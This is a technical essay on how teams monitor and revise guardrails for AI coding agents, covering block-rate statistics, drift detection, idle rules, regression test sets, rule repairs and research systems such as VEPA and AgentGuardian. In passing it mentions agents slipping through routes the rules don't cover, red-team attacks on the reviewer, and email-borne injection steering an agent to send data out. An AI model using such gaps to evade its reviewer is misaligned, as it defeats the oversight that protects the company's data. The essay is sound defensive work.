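1. Blocks fell by 40%, and nobody changed the rules.
2. The guardrail blocks bad calls.
3. So the agent now attempts fewer bad calls.
4. So the new agent behaves better.

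The difference of 400 blocks is too large to be chance. If blocks were independent, its standard error would be about √(1,000 + 600), or 40. One cause can produce several blocks, but chance would be a plausible explanation only if blocks came in clusters of about 25.

A simpler possibility is that the new agent makes more calls per task. In Badertdinov and Golubev's measurements, Opus 4.8 made 33.2 calls per task and Opus 5 made 47.6. If the company's agents changed in the same way, blocks would have fallen from 166 to 143 per 1,000 tasks, a drop of only 14%. A change of settings could have an even larger effect, because Opus 4.8 in Claude Code made 31.3 calls per task at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at extra-high. With those call counts, blocks per 1,000 tasks would have risen slightly, from 157 to 163.

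Other explanations need their own checks:

| Possible explanation | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|
| The agent retries less after a block | Blocks grouped by intention |
| The reviewer has become more lenient | Current reviewer's verdicts on calls recorded before the release |
| New exceptions let more calls skip the reviewer | Share of calls that reach the reviewer |
| People give the agent safer work | Block rate within each type of task |
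| The agent gets less done | Share of tasks completed |

Even if none of these explains the drop, premise 2 is still doubtful, because a guardrail also blocks acceptable calls, and better behavior doesn't remove those mistakes. If only 17% of the original 1,000 blocks were correct, as in the earlier example, an agent that attempted nothing harmful would still trigger about 830 blocks. Better behavior could explain the whole drop to 600 only if at least 400 of the original blocks were correct.

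Now suppose that 500 of them were. The drop could still have happened in at least three ways:

| | Before | Better behavior | Fewer false positives | Uncovered route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable calls | 600 | 120 | 600 | 600 |
| Correct blocks | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| False positives | 500 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Total blocks | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Missed actions | 100 | 20 | 100 | 500 |

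Checking whether each new block was correct would identify the case in which false positives fell, because 83% of the blocks would be correct in that case, compared with 17% in the other two. Reviewers could not use the block log to tell better agent behavior from an uncovered route, because both cases produce the same numbers of correct and mistaken blocks.

The company would have to sample the calls it allowed. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about five missed actions if agents were using a route the rules don't cover, and probably none if they were behaving better. The sample shouldn't be limited to the kinds of call that were risky with the old model, because the new route may look like routine work.

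### Block rates and control charts

The first step in detecting drift is to calculate a block rate for each rule and each version of the agent model. The best denominator is the number of calls the rule could have applied to. For a rule about pushes, that means blocks per 1,000 pushes, including every push regardless of how the agent wrote the command. Separate rates can reveal an increase that a fall in total blocks would hide. In the example, blocks on pushes might have fallen from 800 to 300 while blocks on deletions rose from 200 to 300.

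If some people still use the old model, the team can compare both versions over the same weeks, with the same rules and systems. Because people choose their models, the team should compare similar tasks. Trębacz and colleagues list other figures that OpenAI tracks in production, including how often Codex requests to leave its sandbox, how often users override a denial, and which commands the system often flags for review.

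A control chart then helps to separate a real change from ordinary variation. The team calculates the average block rate p over a stable period and plots each new month against the limits

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of calls in the month. With p = 0.5% and n = 200,000, the limits correspond to about 905 and 1,095 blocks, so a month with 600 is far outside them. These limits are too narrow if blocks come in clusters. It's safer to use the variation between months that the team actually observed, once it has enough of them.

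Drift is harder for small teams to detect. With 2,000 calls a month, the expected number of blocks is 10 and the limits are about 0.5 and 19.5, so a drop to 6 wouldn't stand out. A cumulative chart can detect smaller changes by adding them up. Each month the team adds 8 minus the number of blocks to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Eight is halfway between the old average and the drop the team wants to detect. If the average falls to 6, the total grows by about 2 a month. If the team sets the alarm at 16, or about five standard deviations of the monthly count, it will take about eight months to detect the drop. A team this small will probably learn more by reading the individual blocked actions.

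The team should mark each model release, rule change and system change on the chart. If the rate jumps, the team should find the cause before recalculating the average, because the new limits would make the changed rate look normal.

### Comparing the old and new mixes of calls

Agents can change a great deal without affecting the block rate, so a team should also compare all their calls, including the allowed ones. One simple measure is

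D = ½ × Σ |newᵢ − oldᵢ|

where oldᵢ and newᵢ are the shares of calls in category i. D is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Using Badertdinov and Golubev's figures, with file reads divided into those that use `sed -n` and all others, D is 0.52 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 it is only 0.02.

The categories should describe actions and not just tool names, because one shell tool can read, edit or delete. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a program that sorts calls into ten types of operation. It matched the consensus of six models on 82% of a sample, so part of any measured change may come from sorting errors.

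To interpret D, a team needs to know how much the mix varies when nothing has changed. Badertdinov and Golubev estimated this by splitting the same agent's runs into random halves and comparing them on six measures, such as the number of calls and the share spent exploring. The halves differed on at least one measure in 31% of splits, but on three or more in only 0.8%. Of 60 pairs of different models with similar success rates, 97% differed on three or more measures. A team can likewise split the old model's sessions at random many times, calculate D for each split, and check whether the new model's D is larger than nearly all of them. The samples should be the same size, since smaller ones vary more.

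*AgentAssay* (2026) combines several measures into a "fingerprint" for each run, including how often the agent uses each tool and how long the run is. It compares two versions with Hotelling's T² test:

T² = [n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀS⁻¹d

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and S describes how the measures vary together from run to run. The test gives less weight to measures that normally vary a lot and avoids counting one change twice when two measures move together.

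Such profiles might even reveal a model change that a vendor hasn't announced. Badertdinov and Golubev used eight measures to match 111 agent configurations across two separate sets of repositories, and were right 85% of the time. They caution that differences in the tasks may have made the matching easier, and all their data come from a benchmark.

A large distance can be harmless, since it usually doesn't matter whether an agent reads a file with `sed -n` or another command. The next step is to list the calls that have become much more common, check which rules cover them, and adjudicate a sample of those that no rule covers.

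### Rules that no longer fire

A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may be useless, or it may guard against a rare disaster. Suppose a rule against deleting the production database blocked none of 2.4 million calls in a year, and so interrupted nobody. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about three attempts a year. If losing the database would cost $1 million, even one successful attempt per decade would cost an average of $100,000 a year.

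The team should therefore investigate an unused rule before deciding whether to delete it. The first step is to check whether the thing the rule protects still exists. A rule about a server that the company has shut down is no longer needed, unless someone has reused the server's name.

If the target exists, the team should attempt the forbidden action on a decoy. The rule may fail because the tool has a new name, the new agent writes the command differently, or an exception now applies. A rule that fails needs repair, and it may have provided no protection during its year without blocks. If another rule or the sandbox stops the call first, the idle rule is a backup. In Claude Code, for example, an ask rule never fires on commands that a deny rule also covers. Whether to keep a backup depends mostly on how much the team trusts the layer that acts first.

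If the rule stops the test call, the team should keep it and repeat the test after each model or tool change. Keeping a fixed rule has almost no downside. Keeping a rule written in prose for a model-based reviewer has slightly more, because research that Paixão and colleagues cite suggests that models can follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. The team can merge overlapping rules to reduce that number, but this is a poor reason to delete the only rule that protects the database.

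### A fixed test set

Production data always mix several changes together, but a fixed test set lets a team change one thing at a time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, prompts or main source documents change.

For a guardrail, the set needs two parts. The first is a group of recorded calls, each with its context and an agreed verdict, which the team sends to the new reviewer. The calls and rules are the same, so any difference in the answers must come from the reviewer. The second is a group of whole tasks, which the team gives to the new agent while keeping the reviewer fixed. The team should run both parts several times, since models don't always give the same answer, and save every result in case a vendor withdraws the old model.

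The team should compare results case by case, because a better total can hide new mistakes. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode's reviewer, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, it would now catch about 60 of those and miss about 18 new ones, but the total would show only 42 fewer misses. *Alteron* (2026), which tests new versions of text classifiers, flagged 16 such regressions in 27 reports and found that a new version could be better overall but fail more often on inputs where the decision should have stayed the same.

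A fixed set also becomes less representative as agents change. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) treats a new agent framework as the hardest case because past runs may no longer reflect how the new agent works. Even a single model can behave differently on old cases than it does elsewhere. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, found that the agent began by searching for TypeScript files 82% of the time on prompts from its earlier training data, although the programs were all in Python. It did so only 4% of the time in the final evaluation.

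After each release, a team should add recent production calls to the test set, including calls the guardrail allowed. It should keep the old cases and score them separately so that it can still compare releases.

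## Changing a rule in response to its log

A mistaken block usually makes the agent retry, but whatever caused it will probably cause more mistaken blocks. Once a team has decided which blocks were mistaken, it can look for faults that caused several of them and fix those.

The first step is to group the records by rule, action and stated reason. Grouping by rule alone mixes unrelated cases. For example, a rule against sending data to outsiders might block both a push to one of the company's own repositories and an upload to a public paste site, and only the first block is a mistake. Correct blocks should stay in their groups, because an edit that allows the wrongly blocked actions may also allow the correctly blocked ones.

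Next, someone has to find the cause of each group. The reviewer may lack a fact about the company, the rule may cover more than its author meant, or the agent may be working around a broken tool. Anthropic's documentation for auto mode gives short advice on the repair. If the agent needs a destination throughout its task, the user adds it to the trusted environment. If the user wants a command to run without review from now on, they add an allow rule. If they wanted the action just once, they say so and let the agent retry. All of these end with the blocked action running. A team can also change the agent's instructions or tools so that the agent no longer needs the action, which gives a longer list of choices:

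| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow the rule | A deny rule for every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files. The team replaces it with deny rules for the commands that change something. |
| Add an exception | A soft block on deleting server branches stops agents from clearing out branches that a nightly job creates. The team exempts names that start with `nightly/`. |
| Declare a destination trusted | Agents can't use the company's package registry because nobody has listed it. The team adds it to `environment`. |
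| Require a human decision | Some database migrations are routine and others destroy data, and the reviewer often can't tell which. An ask rule sends each one to a person. |
| Correct the agent's instructions | A project's instruction file says to keep the history tidy, so agents keep trying to overwrite it. The team adds "never force-push", which both the agent and the reviewer read. |
| Repair the tool | A deployment check fails on every run because its certificate has expired, so agents try to skip it. The team renews the certificate. |
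| Change nothing | An engineer wanted one old storage folder deleted but asked vaguely. She names the folder and the agent retries. |

The last step is to choose the smallest repair that works. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview* (2023), describe a tool for server administrators that ranks repairs by the permissions they grant. In the notation for policies used earlier, a repair that changes the written policy from W to W′ newly allows the calls

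New(W′) = {(s, a) : W(s, a) = deny and W′(s, a) = permit}

One repair is smaller than another if it newly allows only part of what the other newly allows. Some repairs can't be ranked this way because each allows something the other doesn't. For example, one might trust a single repository with any content, while another trusts every repository with documentation only. Multiview shows the administrator every repair that has no smaller alternative, and someone who knows the organisation has to choose one.

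### Twenty blocked pushes

Suppose agents working on a company's services also write reference pages and push them to another of the company's repositories, `api-docs`, which is private and which nobody has listed as trusted. Over three weeks, auto mode blocks twenty of these pushes (counting a push and its retries as one) and gives "Data Exfiltration" as the reason each time.

Adjudication finds 15 false positives and five correct blocks. Two of the correctly blocked pushes would have overwritten colleagues' work, and one contained an access token. The other two were to `gh-pages`, a branch that the company's public website is published from, although no user had asked to publish anything.

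| Repair | False positives fixed (of 15) | Bad pushes released (of 5) | What else it newly allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust `api-docs` | 15 | 0, if the other rules work | Confidential text from any project, sent to `api-docs` |
| Trust all the company's repositories | 15 | 0, if the other rules work | The same for every repository, perhaps including public ones |
| Add a prose exception to `allow` | 0 | 0 | Nothing for now |
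| Rewrite the exfiltration rule to ignore pushes | 15 | 1 (the token) | Pushes of private code to any server |
| Add a fixed allow rule for pushes to `api-docs` | 15 | 5 | Any push to that address, with any option |
| Add a fixed allow rule for every `git push` | 15 | 5 | Any push to any server |
| Ask a person each time | Those the person approves | Those the person approves | Nothing without approval |
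| Tell agents to leave the pages for a build job | 15 | 0 | Nothing |
| Provide a publishing script with its own checks | 15 | 0, if the checks work | Whatever the script accepts |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The prose exception fails because it can't override a hard block like the exfiltration rule, but leaving it in the policy could still do harm. If someone later lists `api-docs` as trusted, the hard block will no longer apply to ordinary pushes, and the exception may allow the two pushes that overwrite history, which only a soft block stops.

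The fixed allow rules let all five bad pushes through because a call that matches one never reaches the reviewer. With the repository trusted instead, the reviewer still checks pushes to it. The reviewer should still stop those five because it has separate rules for overwritten history, secrets and publication branches.

Anthropic suggests starting by trusting the company's whole source-control organisation, because this removes the most common false positives. That saves effort if all the repositories are private. If some are public, the reviewer may mistake them for private ones, and an agent could then push confidential design notes to one of them.

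Leaving the decision to a person may not stop the five bad pushes, because people who approve 97% of prompts might well approve those too. A script can enforce its checks more reliably, as long as agents can't edit it. If the script is in the project folder, where auto mode lets agents change files without review, a rule that allows the script to run could end up permitting almost anything.

If the company already has a build job that can copy the pages, correcting the agents' instructions is the best fix. This allows no new actions, and the guardrail still blocks the push if an agent ignores the instruction. Without such a job, trusting only `api-docs` is probably best. Leaving everything as it is means about 15 retries in three weeks, which a team can tolerate while it decides.

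### Why edits tend to loosen the rules

People complain about mistaken blocks but rarely know about harmful actions that got through, so a team that edits its rules only after complaints will mostly loosen them. Excessive permissions can then accumulate because nobody has a reason to report them. If one edit in twenty grants too much, a hundred edits leave about five excessive permissions in place.

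The best evidence on how people respond to denials comes from ordinary servers. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), Xu and colleagues studied cases in which legitimate users were denied access. The study covered 486 real cases, some from question-and-answer sites, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). Administrators resolved 38.1% of the cases with changes that granted too much access, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023). Many of these changes came from trial and error, which Xu and colleagues attribute largely to uninformative error messages.

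People who post on a forum are usually stuck, so the 38.1% figure may overstate the rate for routine repairs. Because the study starts from denials, it also can't find edits that tighten a policy. It shows how often people loosen a rule more than necessary, but not whether policies become looser overall.

More detailed log messages seem to prevent most fixes that allow too much. In one case that Shen and colleagues describe, a file server refused to send a video and logged only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting called `deny_file`, whose pattern matched the video's name. The administrator tried several fixes without knowing this, and some of them opened the server to more users. Shen and colleagues built a program that helps developers add such details to log messages, and tested the improved messages on 32 administrators with six real problems. Administrators with the original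 messages made 27 insecure fixes, and those with the improved ones made 1. A block log that gives only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, like the original messages, doesn't identify what caused the block.

A clear log message doesn't always lead people to the right fix, though. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues had 20 people each try to solve five access problems, some with Multiview's report on the possible repairs and their effects and some without. The fixes were insecure 44% of the time without the report and 2% of the time with it (Shen, 2022, *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*). One problem came with an accurate log message about a missing permission on a folder. Half of the people without the report still got it wrong, and three of them had searched for the message online and copied commands that opened all the related folders to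 every user.

In another problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's admissions pages. Seven of the ten people who tried to fix this without the report made security mistakes. Four added her to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records. Two gave every student access, and two changed file permissions that had nothing to do with the denial. The researchers who built the tool ran this experiment, and a single security expert judged the fixes, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But teams can make similar mistakes with agent permissions, such as allowing every kind of push when they needed only one, putting one developer's exception into the company-wide settings, or opening the sandbox even though the reviewer blocked the call.

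### Permissions written from denial records

SELinux, a security system for Linux, has a tool called `audit2allow` that uses the log of blocked actions to loosen the policy. SELinux labels each process and file, and its policy uses those labels to specify which processes may use which files. When SELinux denies an action, it writes a record. `audit2allow` reads those records and writes rules that would have allowed the denied actions. It cannot suggest stricter rules, because its input contains only denials.

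Suppose an administrator keeps a website in `/srv/myweb/` instead of the usual folder. The files there carry a general label that the web server may not read, so SELinux denies access. A rule generated from the denial with `audit2allow` would let the web server read every file with that label. Giving the website's files the correct label is a narrower fix. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* warns against using `audit2allow` as the first option and tells administrators to check for wrong labels, then for changes to the program's configuration. An older guide, Red Hat's *Allowing Access*, reserves the tool for cases where neither new labels nor SELinux's ready-made policy switches have helped. Some denials don't stop the program from working, so it can be enough to stop logging them.

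The warnings suggest that misuse is a known problem, but they don't measure it. *CloudFix* (2025), a paper on repairing cloud permissions, describes a common workaround in which administrators allow every action on a storage service to avoid denials and narrow the permission later, but it doesn't measure the problem either.

### Allow rules in Claude Code

Many coding-agent users loosen their own rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" have rules for interpreters, such as `python` or `node`, which can run arbitrary code.

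It isn't clear whether the last two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those who made a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users have a very broad rule, which is about 97% of the 49.5% who made any rule. In the second, about 24% of active users have a very broad rule. Either way, many users have granted far more than a single command needs.

This is weaker evidence about how users respond to blocks, because most of these users were probably trying to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of them wrote deny or ask rules. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so those rules matter only outside it.

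Claude Code's own prompts also mostly encourage users to loosen rules. After auto mode has blocked several actions for a user with no entries in `environment`, Claude Code offers to draft some. It can't make a similar offer after a harmful action gets through, because nothing has detected the action. The command that reviews custom rules, `claude auto-mode critique`, looks for entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false positives. The documentation doesn't list overly permissive entries among the problems it checks for. The one exception is that when a user accepts the drafted entries, Claude Code also offers to remove allow rules that automatically approve destructive commands.

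An edit meant to tighten the rules can loosen them. If a team adds one entry to `soft_deny` but leaves out the `$defaults` marker, that entry replaces every built-in soft block, including those on force-pushes and production deployments. The total number of blocks may then fall, which could look like an improvement. Similarly, listing particular servers as sensitive replaces the default check for "prod" in a host's name. A team that adds its renamed production cluster, "atlas", would lose protection for `prod-billing` unless it listed that too.

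### The case for loosening

Strict rules can also reduce safety, because people who find them tiresome may switch them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. It also says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

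The effect on missed actions is easy to calculate. If m is the guardrail's miss rate and b is the share of harmful calls that agents make while it is off, the overall miss rate is

(1 − b)m + b

Suppose a strict guardrail misses 10% of the harmful calls it checks, but 25% of harmful calls occur while it is off. Its overall miss rate is 32.5%. A looser guardrail that misses 20% of the harmful calls it checks, but is off for only 5% of harmful calls, has an overall miss rate of 24%, so it protects the company better.

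Whether this happens depends on why people bypass the checks. Some may do so only on isolated test machines, where an agent can't do much damage, and would continue under looser rules. A company can find out by comparing the share of sessions run with the guardrail off before and after it loosens a rule. If the share falls, that is a reason to fix false positives, but it doesn't justify broad fixes. In the example of the twenty pushes, trusting one repository removes the same 15 interruptions as allowing every push.

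### The permission-ceiling study

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, revised a set of permissions after comparing it with the work that employees might request. The study uses a fictional software company with six departments. Each department has a ceiling, which is the set of permissions its agents may ever use, chosen from 15 such as reading email or querying the database. A language model that saw the company's policy but not the list of permissions wrote 600 requests that employees might make. In a separate step, a model labeled each request with the permissions it needed.

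In the first run, 46 requests needed a permission above the department's ceiling. Noyan reviewed each one, and all described plausible work. The review led to five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Engineers, security staff and analysts receive outside email | Agents in these departments may read email |
| Analysts fetch live data for reports | Their agents may make web requests |
| Finance staff track issues | Their agents may read and write in the issue tracker |
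| Requests went to the sales system for customer data | The ceiling stays; the policy now directs agents to the copy in the data warehouse |
| Legal staff wanted direct database access for privacy requests | The ceiling stays; the policy now sends these requests through the analysts' department |

Noyan then regenerated the requests under the revised policy and found 3 violations, a 93% drop. All 3 were edge cases that didn't justify another change.

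The fall from 46 violations to 3 is weak evidence that the new ceilings are better. A violation is a request that exceeds a ceiling, so raising the ceiling removes violations whether or not the extra permission is wise. If Noyan had given every department all 15 permissions, the count would have been zero. The two counts also come from different sets of requests. The model wrote the second set after reading the clarified policy, so it had been told not to ask for the forbidden workflows.

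Noyan claims only that invented requests can expose gaps in a policy and help people refine it, which is a weaker claim than the percentage might suggest. The five changes support this claim. Noyan's review kept the sales system and the database closed, whereas granting every request would have opened both.

Still, none of the changes removed a permission. The method flags only requests above the ceiling, so it has the same bias as a block log. The wider ceilings also create new risks by letting analysts' agents read outside email and make web requests as well as query the database. An attacker could then use an email to steer an agent into sending data out. Noyan's design has a separate rule against combining database access with web requests, but the study didn't test whether that rule works.

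The number of unacceptable requests that the wider ceilings newly permit is missing. The same data could also help tighten the ceilings. Each request is labeled with the permissions it needs, so someone could list the permissions that no request from a department needed and ask whether that department's agents should have them.

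## Programs that revise rules from feedback

Repairing rules by hand takes time, and several research groups have built programs that propose repairs. The idea is older than AI agents. Companies have long kept logs of who used which file or service, and programs called rule miners read these logs and write access rules that would have permitted the recorded uses. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, trace this work to Xu and Stoller, who derived compact rules from logs in 2014, and to Cotrini and colleagues, who studied sparse logs in 2018. The main worry with sparse logs is that the rules will permit too much.

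To see why, suppose a company has ten teams, each with five engineers and four code repositories. There are 2,000 ways to pair an engineer with a repository. The log contains pushes for only 60 of these pairs, and in each case the engineer pushed to a repository of their own team. Two rules fit the log perfectly:

| Rule | Pairs it permits | Share of those pairs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Any engineer may push to any repository | 2,000 | 3% |
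| Engineers may push to their own team's repositories | 200 | 30% |

A miner that ranks compact rules higher will select the first rule because it is shorter, and will therefore permit 1,940 pairs that nobody has used. The log contains no evidence against this rule because no engineer tried to push to another team's repository. The low share in the last column is a warning sign, but good rules also have a low share when the log contains very few pairs. If it had contained only six, the second rule would also have scored 3%.

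*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies rule mining to agents. During a trial period, people use the agent normally while a monitor records its tool calls. A program then generalises the arguments, for example from several colleagues' email addresses to any address at the company. It also builds a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. After the trial, the guardrail raises an alert or stops the agent when a call doesn't fit the resulting rules. Abaev and colleagues report that the guardrail detected malicious and misleading inputs to two agent applications without disrupting their normal functions.

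The method assumes that nothing harmful happened during the trial. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but frequency is a poor guide to what is acceptable. A yearly certificate renewal might be excluded, while an agent that overwrote colleagues' branches every day would get a rule permitting that. The graph can also permit too much, because each arrow links only two consecutive steps. If one run exported customer records and then read a file, and another read a file and then sent an email, the graph has a path from the export to the email that no run took. The limits on arguments might still stop the email.

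### Rules that a program can check

VEPA starts with no rules and writes them in rounds, as it receives labels that give the correct decision for past events. A language model first converts each agent action into a typed event, a record with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Every field takes its values from a fixed list, which includes "unknown". A rule combines a condition on these fields with a decision, for example:

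data sensitivity = confidential AND recipient = external → refuse

A rule's scope is the set of events that meet its condition. If no active rule covers an event, the policy abstains and a fallback, such as a second language model, decides.

Because the fields and values are fixed, a program can compare rules exactly. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event falls within both scopes. For example, a rule that allows anything a manager has approved conflicts with the rule above, since a manager might approve sending a confidential file to an outsider. The program finds this conflict even if no manager has ever done so. With rules written in prose, a team might not discover it until the event occurred.

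A regression is a labeled event that the old policy decided correctly and the new one doesn't:

Reg(new) = {(e, y) ∈ C : old(e) = y and new(e) ≠ y}

Here e is an event, y is its correct decision, and C is the set of past events that the old policy got right. If the new policy abstains on an event in C, that also counts as a regression.

After each round, the events that the policy decided wrongly or didn't cover go into a failure set. A language model receives examples of these failures and of correct decisions to preserve, then proposes a patch. The patch can add or delete a rule, rewrite a rule's condition, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge rules that make the same decision. In the example, the model might rewrite the manager rule to cover only internal recipients.

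A deterministic verifier then rejects the patch if a rule uses a field or value that isn't on the lists, or if any two rules conflict. If there is a conflict, the verifier sends the language model the two rules and an example event before its next attempt. Passing these checks shows that the rules are valid and consistent, but not that they are sensible, since a single rule that allowed everything would also pass.

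Rule writers can easily overlook missing information. The condition "recipient is not external" is true when the recipient is unknown, so a rule that allows events meeting this condition would let an agent send a file to an unidentified address. Rule writers have to exclude "unknown" explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues warn the language model about this in its instructions, but a rule without the exclusion is valid and could pass the verifier.

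The fixed lists also limit what VEPA can learn. If no field records who owns a branch, no rule can distinguish the user's branch from Maria's, however many labeled deletions the program receives. Someone would have to add the field by hand.

### Trading repairs against regressions

VEPA tries up to 30 patches in each round and gives every valid one two scores. The first measures how well the new policy handles the failures, and the second measures how much it damages decisions that were already correct. Both use macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found, and is high only if both are high.

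A candidate policy stays in contention unless another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Each new attempt starts from one of the surviving candidates, with a preference for those whose decisions differ most from the others'. This keeps the search from polishing one early idea. At the end, VEPA selects the policy with the highest value of

min(repair score, 1 − regression score)

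Suppose one candidate has a repair score of 0.90 and a regression score of 0.30, and another has 0.75 and 0.10. The minimum of the repair score and one minus the regression score is 0.70 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so VEPA chooses the second, although it repairs less.

VEPA therefore penalizes regressions but doesn't forbid them. In one test, it made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA, two systems that keep their safety rules as prose. But the regression score gives equal weight to all mistakes of the same kind. A team would probably not accept a patch that fixed fifty wrongly blocked file uploads but allowed agents to delete the production database. The team would need to add a short list of decisions that no patch may change.

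### How much evidence a rule needs

A rule that passes the verifier has no effect until enough labeled events support it. For each rule, VEPA counts the labeled events within its scope that agree with its decision (s) and those that contradict it (c). It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The rule's error rate q then has the distribution

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

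If there are no contradictions, the upper bound on q at confidence level p is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/(s + 1))

With 20 supporting cases and no errors, the 95% upper bound on a rule's error rate is about 13%, so the rule could still be wrong in about one case out of eight. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 28 such cases.

Nguyen and colleagues use a much weaker test. They set p to 50%, which makes the bound the median, and activate a rule when the median is at most 5%. Thirteen supporting cases are enough. At that point the 95% bound is still 19%, and there is a 49% chance that the true error rate exceeds 5%. They say they chose this setting so that the policy could grow quickly from few labels, and not as a conservative bound. The table gives the number of supporting cases that a rule needs under three standards:

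| Contradicting cases | Median below 5% (VEPA's default) | 95% bound below 10% | 95% bound below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 28 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | 44 | 91 |
| 2 | 51 | 58 | 121 |

VEPA can use different standards for rules that refuse actions and rules that allow them. A mistaken refusal usually leads to a retry, while a mistaken approval can destroy data, so a team might require 13 clean cases for a rule that refuses and 58 for one that allows.

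Even the stricter columns are optimistic, because VEPA tests a new rule on all past labeled events, including those the language model used to write it. A rule with a true error rate of 10% has a 25% chance of agreeing with 13 random cases. A search that tries 30 patches can easily find such a rule, and a model that has read the cases can write one to fit them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing each rule on cases kept out of the search, or only on events that arrive after the rule is written, although rules would then take longer to become active. They also point out that the formula applies to a single check, whereas VEPA repeats the check every round and so has more chances to activate a bad rule.

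The formula also treats the cases as independent. Thirteen pushes from one agent's session on one afternoon are closer to a single case, so a team should count supporting cases by intention, as it would when calculating precision.

### Results on recorded runs

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded agent runs from three benchmarks: ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. About half the runs were unsafe. Each system decided a batch of cases, then received the correct labels for a random half of them before the next batch. The final macro F1 scores were:

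| Test | VEPA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ATBench | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| All three benchmarks mixed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mixed, over 20 rounds instead of 10 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Mixed, with labels for only 5% of cases | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mixed, with 10% of the labels flipped | 0.81 | 0.77 |

By the last round, VEPA's active rules covered about 80% of new cases on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. The main comparisons score every system on only the cases that VEPA's rules covered. This is a fair test of the rules, but VEPA is not penalized for abstaining on a hard case. In a separate test, a language model decided the cases that no rule covered, and the combined system still had the highest score.

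Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see which ones matter, counting every abstention as an error. Removing the verifier lowered the final score by 0.13. Using a simpler search that kept only its latest candidate lowered it by 0.04, and removing the evidence test lowered it by 0.03. The 0.03 figure probably understates the value of the evidence test, because removing the test leaves more rules active, which reduces the number of abstentions counted as errors.

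These scores are too low for a guardrail that runs unattended. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and errors spread evenly, a guardrail with an F1 of 0.86 would wrongly block about 14% of acceptable actions, compared with about 0.4% for auto mode's reviewer on Anthropic's own traffic. Benchmark cases are harder than routine work, so the real rate would probably be lower. But VEPA's lead over other adaptive systems doesn't show that it would do better than an existing guardrail.

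### Other ways to limit a bad change

Three other systems revise their rules from feedback. PolicyBank (Choi and colleagues) keeps a written memory of how an agent should interpret its policy. ActGov (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft small changes to formal rules before deployment. SafeCoEvo (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revises an agent's safety instructions after every task and occasionally retrains the model that judges its actions.

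| System | Feedback | What may change | What stops a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian | Recorded runs assumed to be harmless | Permitted arguments and tool sequences | A frequency threshold or manual review |
| VEPA | Correct decisions for a sample of events | Formal rules | The verifier, the regression score and the evidence test |
| PolicyBank | A developer's verdict and explanation after each test task | Notes on when the agent may use each tool | Later feedback |
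| ActGov | Tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks from a development set | Formal rules and the facts they use | A limit on each patch's size, a solver and an administrator |
| SafeCoEvo | The benchmark's verdict on each task | Prompts, memory, skills, permissions and the judging model | Limits on retraining and a separate validation set |

PolicyBank has the weakest protection against a bad change, but its results show how much an explanation helps. Each note describes when a tool's use is permitted, what the agent must check first, and how the intended policy differs from the written one. After a task, a language model reads the record of the task and the developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or leaves the memory alone. Choi and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks where following the written policy gives the wrong result. (They found these tasks by looking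 for contradictions between the benchmark's policy and its answer key, and treated the answer key as the intended policy.)

On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 1% to 74%, compared with 90% when people supplied the correct interpretation directly. With only a pass or fail verdict, the success rate reached 31%, and the chance of solving a task in all four attempts was zero, compared with 48% with explanations. A team that marks a block as a false positive should also record why, because the verdict alone doesn't show which part of the rule was wrong.

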